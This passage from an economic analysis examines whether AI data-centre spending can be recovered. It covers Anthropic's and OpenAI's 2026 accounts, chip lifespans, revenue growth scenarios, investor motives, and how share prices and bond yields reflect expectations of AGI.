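| Bain | About $1.5 trillion a year | – | $6 trillion by 2031 |

With no return at all, Sheridan's companies would need $920 billion over three years, or $307 billion a year, which almost exactly matches Hammond's figure, the other Goldman estimate. The first three rows cover spending through the end of 2027, and their estimates all fall between $300 billion and $630 billion a year. The trillions in the lower rows are for spending that mostly hasn't happened yet. Bain's $6 trillion is four times the yearly spending Bain expects, so it seems to describe an industry that can comfortably keep building, rather than one that only recovers its costs.

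Confusing these figures can produce absurd results. Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, reports Bernstein and Cummings as saying that AI revenue must triple or quadruple next year and in every year of the following decade. At that rate, revenue would grow from about $180 billion to more than world output within seven years. Bernstein and Cummings's own ten-year total requires far less growth.

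The larger estimates also assume that companies will keep spending whatever happens. If revenue disappointed in 2027, they could order fewer chips for 2029 and would then need less revenue. This is a good reason not to treat $13 trillion as the bar for today's investors. But companies are less able to cut back than their capital expenditure suggests, because they have also made about $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments, which Sheridan's calculation leaves out.

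### Anthropic's accounts

Much of the hyperscalers' AI revenue comes from renting computing power to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither has another large business to fund that computing power, so both depend on customers or new investors to pay for it.

Anthropic's revenue has grown very fast. The table uses figures from the company's share-sale filings, as reported in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

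| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | – | 144% | 47% |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | – | 19% | 15% |

In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was only $1.4 billion. The adjusted margin leaves out share-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations to charity. (Earlier reports put the third quarter at $16.8 billion with an 11% margin, but those figures were preliminary.)

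Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, but little of it came from running the business. The company had borrowed through notes that convert into shares. When the shares became more valuable, accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss, even though it paid out no cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains an $80 billion loss in the first half of the year the same way, and notes that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in those months.

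The operating loss is more informative. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. It expects this extra expense to shrink as long-term capacity becomes available. Price cuts and discounts on new models also reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, which is small next to the $5.4 billion increase.

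To get cheaper capacity, Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, up from roughly $800 billion in its first filing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected payments. The $895 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

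But the payments run over about two decades. Spread evenly, they would come to $45 billion a year, little more than the $40 billion a year Anthropic now spends on computing power. They probably won't be even, since chips don't last twenty years and several large contracts end much sooner. The contract with SpaceX costs $15 billion a year until May 2029, though either side can end it with 90 days' notice. The commitments will be a bargain compared with short-term contracts if Anthropic keeps growing, but many of them will be fixed costs it can't easily escape if its revenue stops growing.

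### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI's position is weaker. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, nearly three times the figure a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the quarter, presumably without the adjustments.

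Growth then stopped, at least for two months. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, OpenAI's annualized revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's own expectations. This is consistent with the $10 billion quarter, because sales grew during the quarter and its last weeks brought in more than the average. The annualized figure also includes OpenAI's projection of how much customers will use its products, which makes it less certain than revenue already received.

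Two flat months may be due to one unpopular model rather than a saturated market. Early testers disliked GPT-6.2, and OpenAI says annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. But if customers left because of one disappointing release, they could leave because of another.

Bernstein and Cummings calculated that in 2025 Anthropic lost $1.76 for every dollar of revenue and OpenAI lost $1.60. Relative to revenue, both losses were more than double Uber's in 2016 and over five times Amazon's in 1999. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's operating loss was only about three cents per dollar of revenue, while OpenAI's was still about $1.35. Revenue can therefore nearly catch up with costs within a year, but Anthropic's progress doesn't mean OpenAI will do the same.

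Neither company is about to run out of money. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available in September, including a credit line, and raised a record $81.3 billion in its November IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But OpenAI has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the amount and its valuation.

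### Forecasts compared with results

Companies' long-range revenue forecasts have been too low. The Information reported in February 2025 that Anthropic expected $12 billion of revenue in 2027, or $34.5 billion in its most optimistic case, but Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in just the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI told investors in early 2025 to expect about $29 billion in 2026. It took in nearly $17 billion in the second and third quarters and would take in another $12.5 billion in the fourth at its present rate. With first-quarter revenue added, it should beat its forecast.

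Their costs, like their revenue, have exceeded forecasts. In September 2025 OpenAI expected to use up $17 billion of cash in 2026. It now expects to use up $45 billion, an amount it had not planned to reach until 2028. OpenAI's shortfall in November also shows that a company can beat a forecast made two years ago and still miss one made a few months ago.

Sceptics have had trouble with dates as well. In 2024 Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, questioned whether AI would earn back what companies were spending on it, and estimated that the payoff would take 18 months to two years. He was still asking the question in June 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026). Bernstein and Cummings called AI a bubble in October 2025. By the following September, AI companies' shares had risen by more than 25%, though higher share prices don't show that the revenue will come.

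### How long the chips keep earning

Hyperscalers spread the cost of AI chips over five or six years in their accounts. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* estimates that the chips have a useful life of only one to three years. In support, it cites an anonymous Google engineer who said that heavily used chips physically last one to two years, or three at most. It also calculates that a three-year-old Nvidia H100 costs about five times as much per token to run as the newer GB200.

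If the chips lasted three years instead of five, the revenue needed in Sheridan's calculation would rise from about $473 billion a year to about $636 billion, because annual depreciation on the 2026 and 2027 investments would rise from $276 billion to about $438 billion. Even with a five-year life, depreciation is larger than the $164 billion of operating profit that the companies need for a 15% return.

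However, there is little evidence for a chip life of one to three years. One engineer's opinion is weak evidence of average failure rates. An old chip is also worth running as long as customers pay more than its electricity and upkeep cost, even if a new chip would do the same work more cheaply. While demand exceeds supply, companies can't replace every old chip.

As a chip ages, the first thing to decline is the rent it can earn. Chip performance per dollar improves about 1.49-fold a year, so in a well-supplied market the rent for an existing chip should fall by about a third each year. The $100 billion of chips in the earlier example would then have to earn about $47 billion in the first year to break even over five years, because by the fifth year they would earn less than $10 billion. A late start would cost even more than the earlier table suggests, because chips earn the most in their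 early years.

Today's rents are high enough to allow for some decline. Morgan Stanley assumes that a gigawatt of rented AI chips brings in $22.9 billion a year, about twice the $11.6 billion that Sheridan's companies need. If that rent fell by a third every year, it would still average about $12 billion over five years. Chips kept busy for five years could therefore roughly meet Sheridan's target even as they became outdated. They would fall short if customers stopped renting them after three years, or if so many new data centres opened that rents fell faster.

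### How fast revenue has to grow

Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that it then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The paper also cites an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year.

If this market's revenue has to reach $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion by 2030, it must grow 12- to 15-fold in four years, almost doubling every year. Bernstein and Cummings describe the same target as five to six times current revenue, which implies a starting point of about $500 billion and growth of 50% to 57% a year. They say their estimate uses the most general assumptions possible, so it probably counts sales that the narrower estimate leaves out.

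You and Bye think growth will eventually slow as the market matures, perhaps from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50% and finally to 20% or 30%. They don't say when. The table starts from $200 billion in August 2026 and applies this slowdown from three starting points. It also assumes, for illustration, that half of all AI revenue reaches the owners of data centres. (Anthropic spent almost 60% of its third-quarter revenue on computing power.)

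| Growth in each of the next four years | AI revenue a year by August 2030 | Data-centre owners' revenue, 2028–30 |
|---|---|---|
| 3x, 2x, 1.5x, 1.3x | $2.3 trillion | $2.7 trillion |
| 2x, 1.5x, 1.3x, 1.25x | $1.0 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 1.5x, 1.3x, 1.25x, 1.2x | $0.6 trillion | $0.7 trillion |

Sheridan's six companies need $920 billion of revenue in 2028–30 to break even on their 2026 and 2027 investments, and $1.42 trillion to earn a 15% return. They would do very well on the fastest path, and would recover their money and earn a modest return on the middle one. On the slowest path they would lose money, even though AI revenue would have tripled. Returns on the middle path would be lower than this estimate suggests, because chips bought after 2027 will compete for the same revenue.

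None of these paths requires AGI. If AI just keeps improving and spreading, it might earn enough to pay for what companies are building in 2026 and 2027. The spending planned after that is much harder to justify. Goldman expects the six companies to invest another $4.14 trillion between 2028 and 2030, and only the fastest path comes near the revenue needed to support that.

Even if revenue grows, shareholders get nothing from it while it all goes into the next data centre. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, calls this a "looming math problem" (Pringle, 2026, *AI investors face a 'looming math problem,' warns top economist*). Reinvesting everything makes sense as long as each new data centre earns a good return, but a company that always postpones the payoff until the next generation of chips never has to show that the last generation earned back its cost.

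The hyperscalers' best evidence of future revenue is their order backlog. By mid-2026 customers had committed to buy about $1.69 trillion of future cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, roughly two and a half times the figure a year earlier. These three companies need about $1 trillion of revenue in 2028–30, so existing orders would cover it if customers paid on time. But a sizeable share of the backlog comes from a few AI companies that depend on investors. Anthropic's commitments to Google and Amazon alone equal about 13% of it. These orders are much less secure than those from a bank or a retailer, because the AI companies must first raise the money to pay for them.

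### The shortfall that would settle the matter

Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue in August 2027 will be an early sign. If it is below about $160 billion, it will have grown by only half in a year, as on the slowest path. If it is above $300 billion, AI would, in You and Bye's view, eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if models stopped improving.

The 2026 and 2027 investments will have failed if the six companies' AI revenue in 2028 and 2029 totals less than $500 billion. The companies would then need at least $420 billion in 2030 to break even, two-thirds more than the average of the previous two years. That revenue would have to come from chips that were already three or four years old, an age when chips normally earn less. The revenue total should exclude payments that AI companies make with money the six companies invested in them, because those payments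 only return the six companies' own money.

This conclusion could change if chips last longer. If companies were still renting out their 2026 chips at good prices in 2032, the later income might make up some of the loss. AGI arriving in 2031 would not make up the loss unless it made the old chips valuable again. It might make the next data centres very profitable, but many investors in the first ones would already have taken their losses.

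## Whether investors are betting on AGI at all

Many of the people who finance AI may not be counting on AGI. Companies could have other motives for building the same data centres, although debates about timelines often assume that they spend so much because they expect AGI soon. If other motives explain most of the spending, then the spending is poor evidence that AGI is near, and bad news about AGI would do little to stop it.

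### Four motives and how to tell them apart

The most ordinary motive for investing is current demand. A cloud company buys more chips because it can't serve all its customers with the ones it has. An investor could also think AGI is unlikely but expect it to be so profitable that even a small chance justifies the investment. A company could spend because it fears falling behind its rivals. And someone could buy shares in an AI company just because they expect to sell them later at a higher price.

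Fear of rivals can lead companies to spend money on AI that they would all prefer not to spend, even if none of them believes in AGI. Suppose two companies each have a business worth $200 billion and can spend $100 billion on AI. If only one spends, it takes $120 billion of business from the other and ends up with $220 billion, while its rival is left with $80 billion. If both spend, neither wins customers and each ends up with $100 billion. Each company does better by spending, whatever the other does, but both would still have $200 billion if neither had spent.

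Investors' motives are hard to tell apart while sales, model abilities and share prices are all rising, but investors with different motives should react differently when one of these falls.

| Motive | Spending should rise with | Spending should stop after |
|---|---|---|
| Present demand | Orders and paid use | Chips standing idle, even if models keep improving |
| Small chance of an enormous payoff | Evidence that AGI is nearer | Evidence that AGI is distant, or that owners couldn't keep the profits |
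| Fear of falling behind | Rivals' spending | A limit that binds every company |
| Resale | Share prices | A fall in share prices, even if sales keep growing |

Current demand explains some of the spending, since customers have ordered more computing power than the cloud companies can yet supply. In October 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could add it. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges underestimating how much computing power it would need.

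Other executives have given reasons that go beyond current orders. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on an earnings call in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors in October 2025 that the company was building to be ready for the most optimistic cases, in which superintelligence comes early. If it came late, Meta could use the extra computing power in its existing business. Zuckerberg was openly betting on something like AGI, but he had a fallback that would limit the loss.

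These explanations are only moderately good evidence, because a company spending mainly out of fear probably wouldn't tell its shareholders, although Pichai came close to doing so.

Suppliers have another reason to invest that has little to do with AGI. The data company PitchBook (2026) describes Amazon and Google as Anthropic's largest shareholders. Both can profit from their stakes through cloud sales even if Anthropic never builds AGI.

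Resale is the hardest motive to detect, because anyone who buys shares hopes they will go up. Mowshowitz warns that Anthropic's shareholders should expect no dividends, so for now they can make money only by selling their shares. A speculator, unlike other shareholders, would not want the shares if they had to hold them for ten years.

Anthropic's shares attracted plenty of buyers. On 17 November 2026, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The next day Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and raised the number to 980 million. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million, bringing the sale to about $93.5 billion. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for retail investors.

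Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million of the 980 million shares, or 2.4%. That is some evidence that early investors weren't in a hurry to sell, but shareholders in a newly listed company usually have to wait some months before they can sell freely. If many sell as soon as they can, that would suggest they had invested in order to resell.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, comes close to making AGI part of the business plan. Reuters, quoted in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026), described it as a bet that AI will change the world economy more than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did. A change that large would more than meet this report's definition of transformative AI.

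Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, summarises the core plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. He says Anthropic also claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

That is stronger than the filing's own words, at least in the passages that journalists have quoted. Anthropic states that its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warns that it may not notice a significant acceleration in its own progress until afterwards (quoted in Carpenter, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO statement*). Both statements come from risk warnings, which companies write partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding something. A warning about an acceleration therefore doesn't show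 that managers expect one. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said of recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet" and that it is not inevitable.

The company's critics take the ambition seriously. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) quotes a statement that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". Fear of rivals would explain this behaviour as well as a wish for AGI's profits would. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic wants to slow down only if the whole industry does, which is what a company trapped in the two-company example would want. (It has since delayed one training run by six weeks on its own.)

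Much of the prospectus concerns ordinary business. Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends largely on having the best models. *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (Kitson, 2026) identifies three threats to the company: rivals that are catching up, collapsing prices and growing bills. A delay in AGI isn't one of these threats, and they wouldn't necessarily go away if AGI came early.

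### The argument from a small chance

The expected value of a bet is the probability of winning multiplied by the prize. A 5% chance of $100 billion is worth $5 billion on average, so an investor should probably buy it for $2 billion if they can afford to lose the money. Venture capitalists invest this way. Most of their companies fail, but a few return enough to cover the losses.

The argument becomes unreliable when the probability is tiny, because a large enough prize can then justify any price. A 1% chance of $150 trillion is worth $1.5 trillion. A 0.1% chance of $1,500 trillion is worth the same, although that prize is about three times all the household wealth in the world. Venture capitalists can check their estimates against the record of hundreds of earlier startups. There is no such record for AGI, so nobody can say whether a particular company's chance is 1% or 0.1%, a difference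 that changes the value of a bet on the same prize tenfold.

Investors can also count the same profits more than once. If the shareholders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each gave their own company a 40% chance of winning most of AGI's profits, the chances would add up to 160%. If several companies succeeded, competition between them would reduce the total profits.

The winner's shareholders might not receive the profits, either. That depends on who controls the company as well as on taxes and nationalisation. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake can appoint most of the board. The law also requires the company to balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. So if Anthropic built AGI and decided to give away much of the benefit, other shareholders could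 do little about it.

Nolan notes that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. An investor should count only the futures in which AGI arrives, their company wins, and people survive to pay them.

### The probability in Anthropic's share price

Anthropic's offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. To see how large a chance of AGI that price implies, suppose there are two possible futures. In the ordinary one, Anthropic's revenue reaches $300 billion in 2031, up from $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. A quarter of the 2031 revenue, or $75 billion, is profit, and investors value the company at 20 times that profit, or $1.5 trillion. At a 10% cost of capital, $1.5 trillion in five years is worth $0.93 trillion today.

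In the other future, Anthropic builds AGI and earns a profit of $1 trillion a year by 2031. At the same multiple it would be worth $20 trillion then, or $12.4 trillion today. If *p* is the probability of this future, the price is fair when

1.5 = 12.4*p* + 0.93(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives 0.57/11.47, or about 5%.

This 5% is the probability that AGI arrives by 2031 and that Anthropic in particular makes $1 trillion a year from it, not the probability of AGI alone. An investor could reach 5% by giving AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2031 and Anthropic a 10% chance of making that much if it did, or by giving AGI a 10% chance and Anthropic a 50% chance. The share price can't show which of these views is typical.

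The answer also depends heavily on the two futures. The table gives the implied probability for other assumptions.

| Revenue in 2031 without AGI | AGI profit of $1 trillion a year | $500 billion a year | $200 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | 9% | 18% | 51% |
| $300 billion | 5% | 11% | 37% |
| $500 billion | none needed | none needed | none needed |

The price makes sense without AGI if Anthropic's revenue reaches about $483 billion in 2031, which would take growth of 48% a year. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Keeping 25% of the 2031 revenue as profit would be harder, because the company made a small operating loss in that same quarter and its rivals keep cutting prices. Still, Gruber's view that the offering makes sense only if Anthropic is about to win a race to "godlike" superintelligence is too strong, because a very successful software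 company could be worth $1.5 trillion.

The price change since spring also seems to have more to do with sales than with AGI. In May 2026 Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Under the assumptions that give a 5% probability in November that Anthropic will profit from AGI, the May valuation implies only 0.3%. It is more likely that investors raised their forecasts of ordinary sales, which more than tripled between the first and third quarters, than that they became 17 times as confident that Anthropic would profit from AGI.

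### The interest-rate test

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a test that doesn't require guessing which company will win. It uses real interest rates, meaning rates after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and some will want to borrow against their future income, so lenders can charge more. People who expect AI to kill them have little reason to save either. Either belief should raise real interest rates if enough people hold it. In the simplest version,

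*r* = *δ* + *θg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person. *δ* measures how much people prefer having money now to having it later, and includes the chance that they won't be alive to spend it. *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If *θ* is 1, someone whose consumption doubles gets half as much benefit from another dollar. With *δ* at 1%, *θ* at 1 and expected growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone became certain of 10% growth, the rate would be 11%.

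Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued in 2023 that investors saw little chance of transformative AGI by 2043. If investors expected it, they reasoned, interest rates should be high, and so should the price of anything AGI would need. Shares in companies that AGI could replace should be cheap. Since then the shares of AI companies have soared, but real interest rates have moved much less. Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly −1% at the end of 2021, about 1.5% when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and a little under 2% at the end of 2025. Most of the rise came before ChatGPT, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation. The bond investor PIMCO finds no consistent evidence that rates have risen in response to AI.

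This is good evidence that investors as a group don't think explosive growth is likely soon, but much weaker evidence that they see no small chance of it. Suppose *θ* is 1 and investors see a 10% chance that growth is about to jump from 2% to 30% a year and stay there. The yield on a ten-year bond would then rise by only about 1.1 percentage points, and on a thirty-year bond by about 0.4. The bond keeps its full value in the other 90% of cases, so its price falls by only about a tenth, even if it would be almost worthless to people who had become that rich. At a 50% chance, the ten-year yield would rise unmistakably, by about seven points.

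Investors could also expect AGI without expecting explosive growth. If bottlenecks limit the extra growth to about 1.8 percentage points a year and *θ* is 1, even complete certainty that AGI is coming would raise real rates by only about 1.8 points. Government borrowing and central banks can easily move rates by that much.

### How bonds react to new models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at how interest rates change when investors learn something about AI, rather than whether rates are high. The July 2026 version examines US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

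Yields fell, although the simple theory predicts that good news about growth should raise them. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by whether Metaculus's forecast date for AGI had moved earlier or later. The falls were concentrated around releases that had moved it earlier. Dropping any one, two or three releases didn't change the pattern, and neither did controlling for other economic news.

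In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, with *θ* at 2, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or an end to scarcity, by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by *θ* but not this chance. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, presented the first version of the paper and answered the question in the title with "No". Andrews and Farboodi, however, conclude that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moves the price of bonds that have no direct connection to it.

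The simple model implies a total effect that is hard to believe. If each of the 30 releases had permanently lowered expected growth by 0.049 points, investors would have cut their forecast of annual growth by about 1.5 points in total, which is most of the growth Americans are used to. Either the effect fades after the six weeks, or yields fall for some other reason.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other reasons. AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, so that the people who buy safe bonds expect to be poorer even though the economy grows faster. The owners of AI companies may also save most of their gains, which would increase the demand for bonds. Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that holders of government bonds gain from faster productivity growth because it improves the government's finances and so makes its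 bonds safer. Investors accept a lower yield on safer bonds.

Another result seems to favour the explanations based on who gets the gains. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) repeated the analysis for open-weight models. According to Andrews and Farboodi, yields rose around those releases but fell around closed ones. If a closed model mainly enriches its owners and an open one spreads the gains, the people who price bonds should expect to be richer only after the open release. The explanation based on government finances fits less well, because those finances would probably improve in both cases.

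Another study points in the opposite direction from the falling yields. Wachter and Wachter, whom Andrews and Farboodi cite, infer from technology companies' capital expenditure and the industry's own forecasts that the companies expect high but very uncertain economic growth. This inference assumes that companies invest because they expect the growth, but a company that spends out of fear would look the same in the data.

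### AI shares in November 2026

Share prices in late November are just as hard to interpret. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that major American share indexes fell to seven-month lows on 19 November, Anthropic's first day of trading, because of worries about the outlook for AI. Asian markets fell by up to 4% in early trading the next day. Anthropic's own shares rose 17% on their first day to just over $97, which is close to the long-run average first-day rise for American offerings.

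An index falls for many reasons, and these indexes include banks and oil companies as well as chipmakers. Investors also needed more than $80 billion to buy Anthropic's shares, and some probably sold other shares to raise the money. Sam Altman said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, but he had an interest in saying so because OpenAI plans to sell its own shares in 2027.

The falls came nine days after the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. If share prices depended mainly on when AGI will arrive, and investors had believed that forecast, AI shares should have risen. But by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's reasoning, if investors did expect AGI, most shares would fall and Anthropic's would rise, roughly as happened, because AGI could replace many of the other companies. Two days of trading aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

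How companies respond to a long fall in their share prices would be more informative. If the hyperscalers kept ordering chips after their shares had fallen for a year because customers were still waiting for capacity, present demand would be their main motive. If they cut orders within a quarter or two while sales were still growing, they would have been relying on optimistic shareholders more than they admitted.

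### Four possible outcomes

An investor's return depends on when AGI arrives and on who keeps the profits. In the table, "early" means by about 2029, soon enough for chips bought in 2026 to earn back much of their price. Bond yields are better evidence than share prices of when investors expect AGI, because fast growth should affect yields whoever makes the profit. Share prices are better evidence of who investors expect to keep the profits.

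| | What investors in 2026 and 2027 get | What markets would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| AGI early, profits kept | Enormous returns for the owners of the winning companies, unless governments take them. Shareholders of the losing companies could still lose everything. | AI shares soar. Real interest rates rise, unless most of the gains go to a few people who save them. |
| AGI early, profits competed away | Model makers don't recover their training costs. Data-centre owners do well only while chips are scarce. Customers get most of the gain. | Real interest rates rise while AI shares fall. |
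| AGI late, profits kept | A modest return if sales of ordinary AI keep growing quickly. Anyone who paid extra for a chance of AGI loses that part. | AI shares follow sales and margins. Real interest rates hardly react to AI. |
| AGI late, profits competed away | Heavy losses for shareholders and many lenders. Later buyers get the data centres cheaply. | AI shares and the value of loans to AI companies fall together. Real interest rates stay low or fall as investment dries up. |
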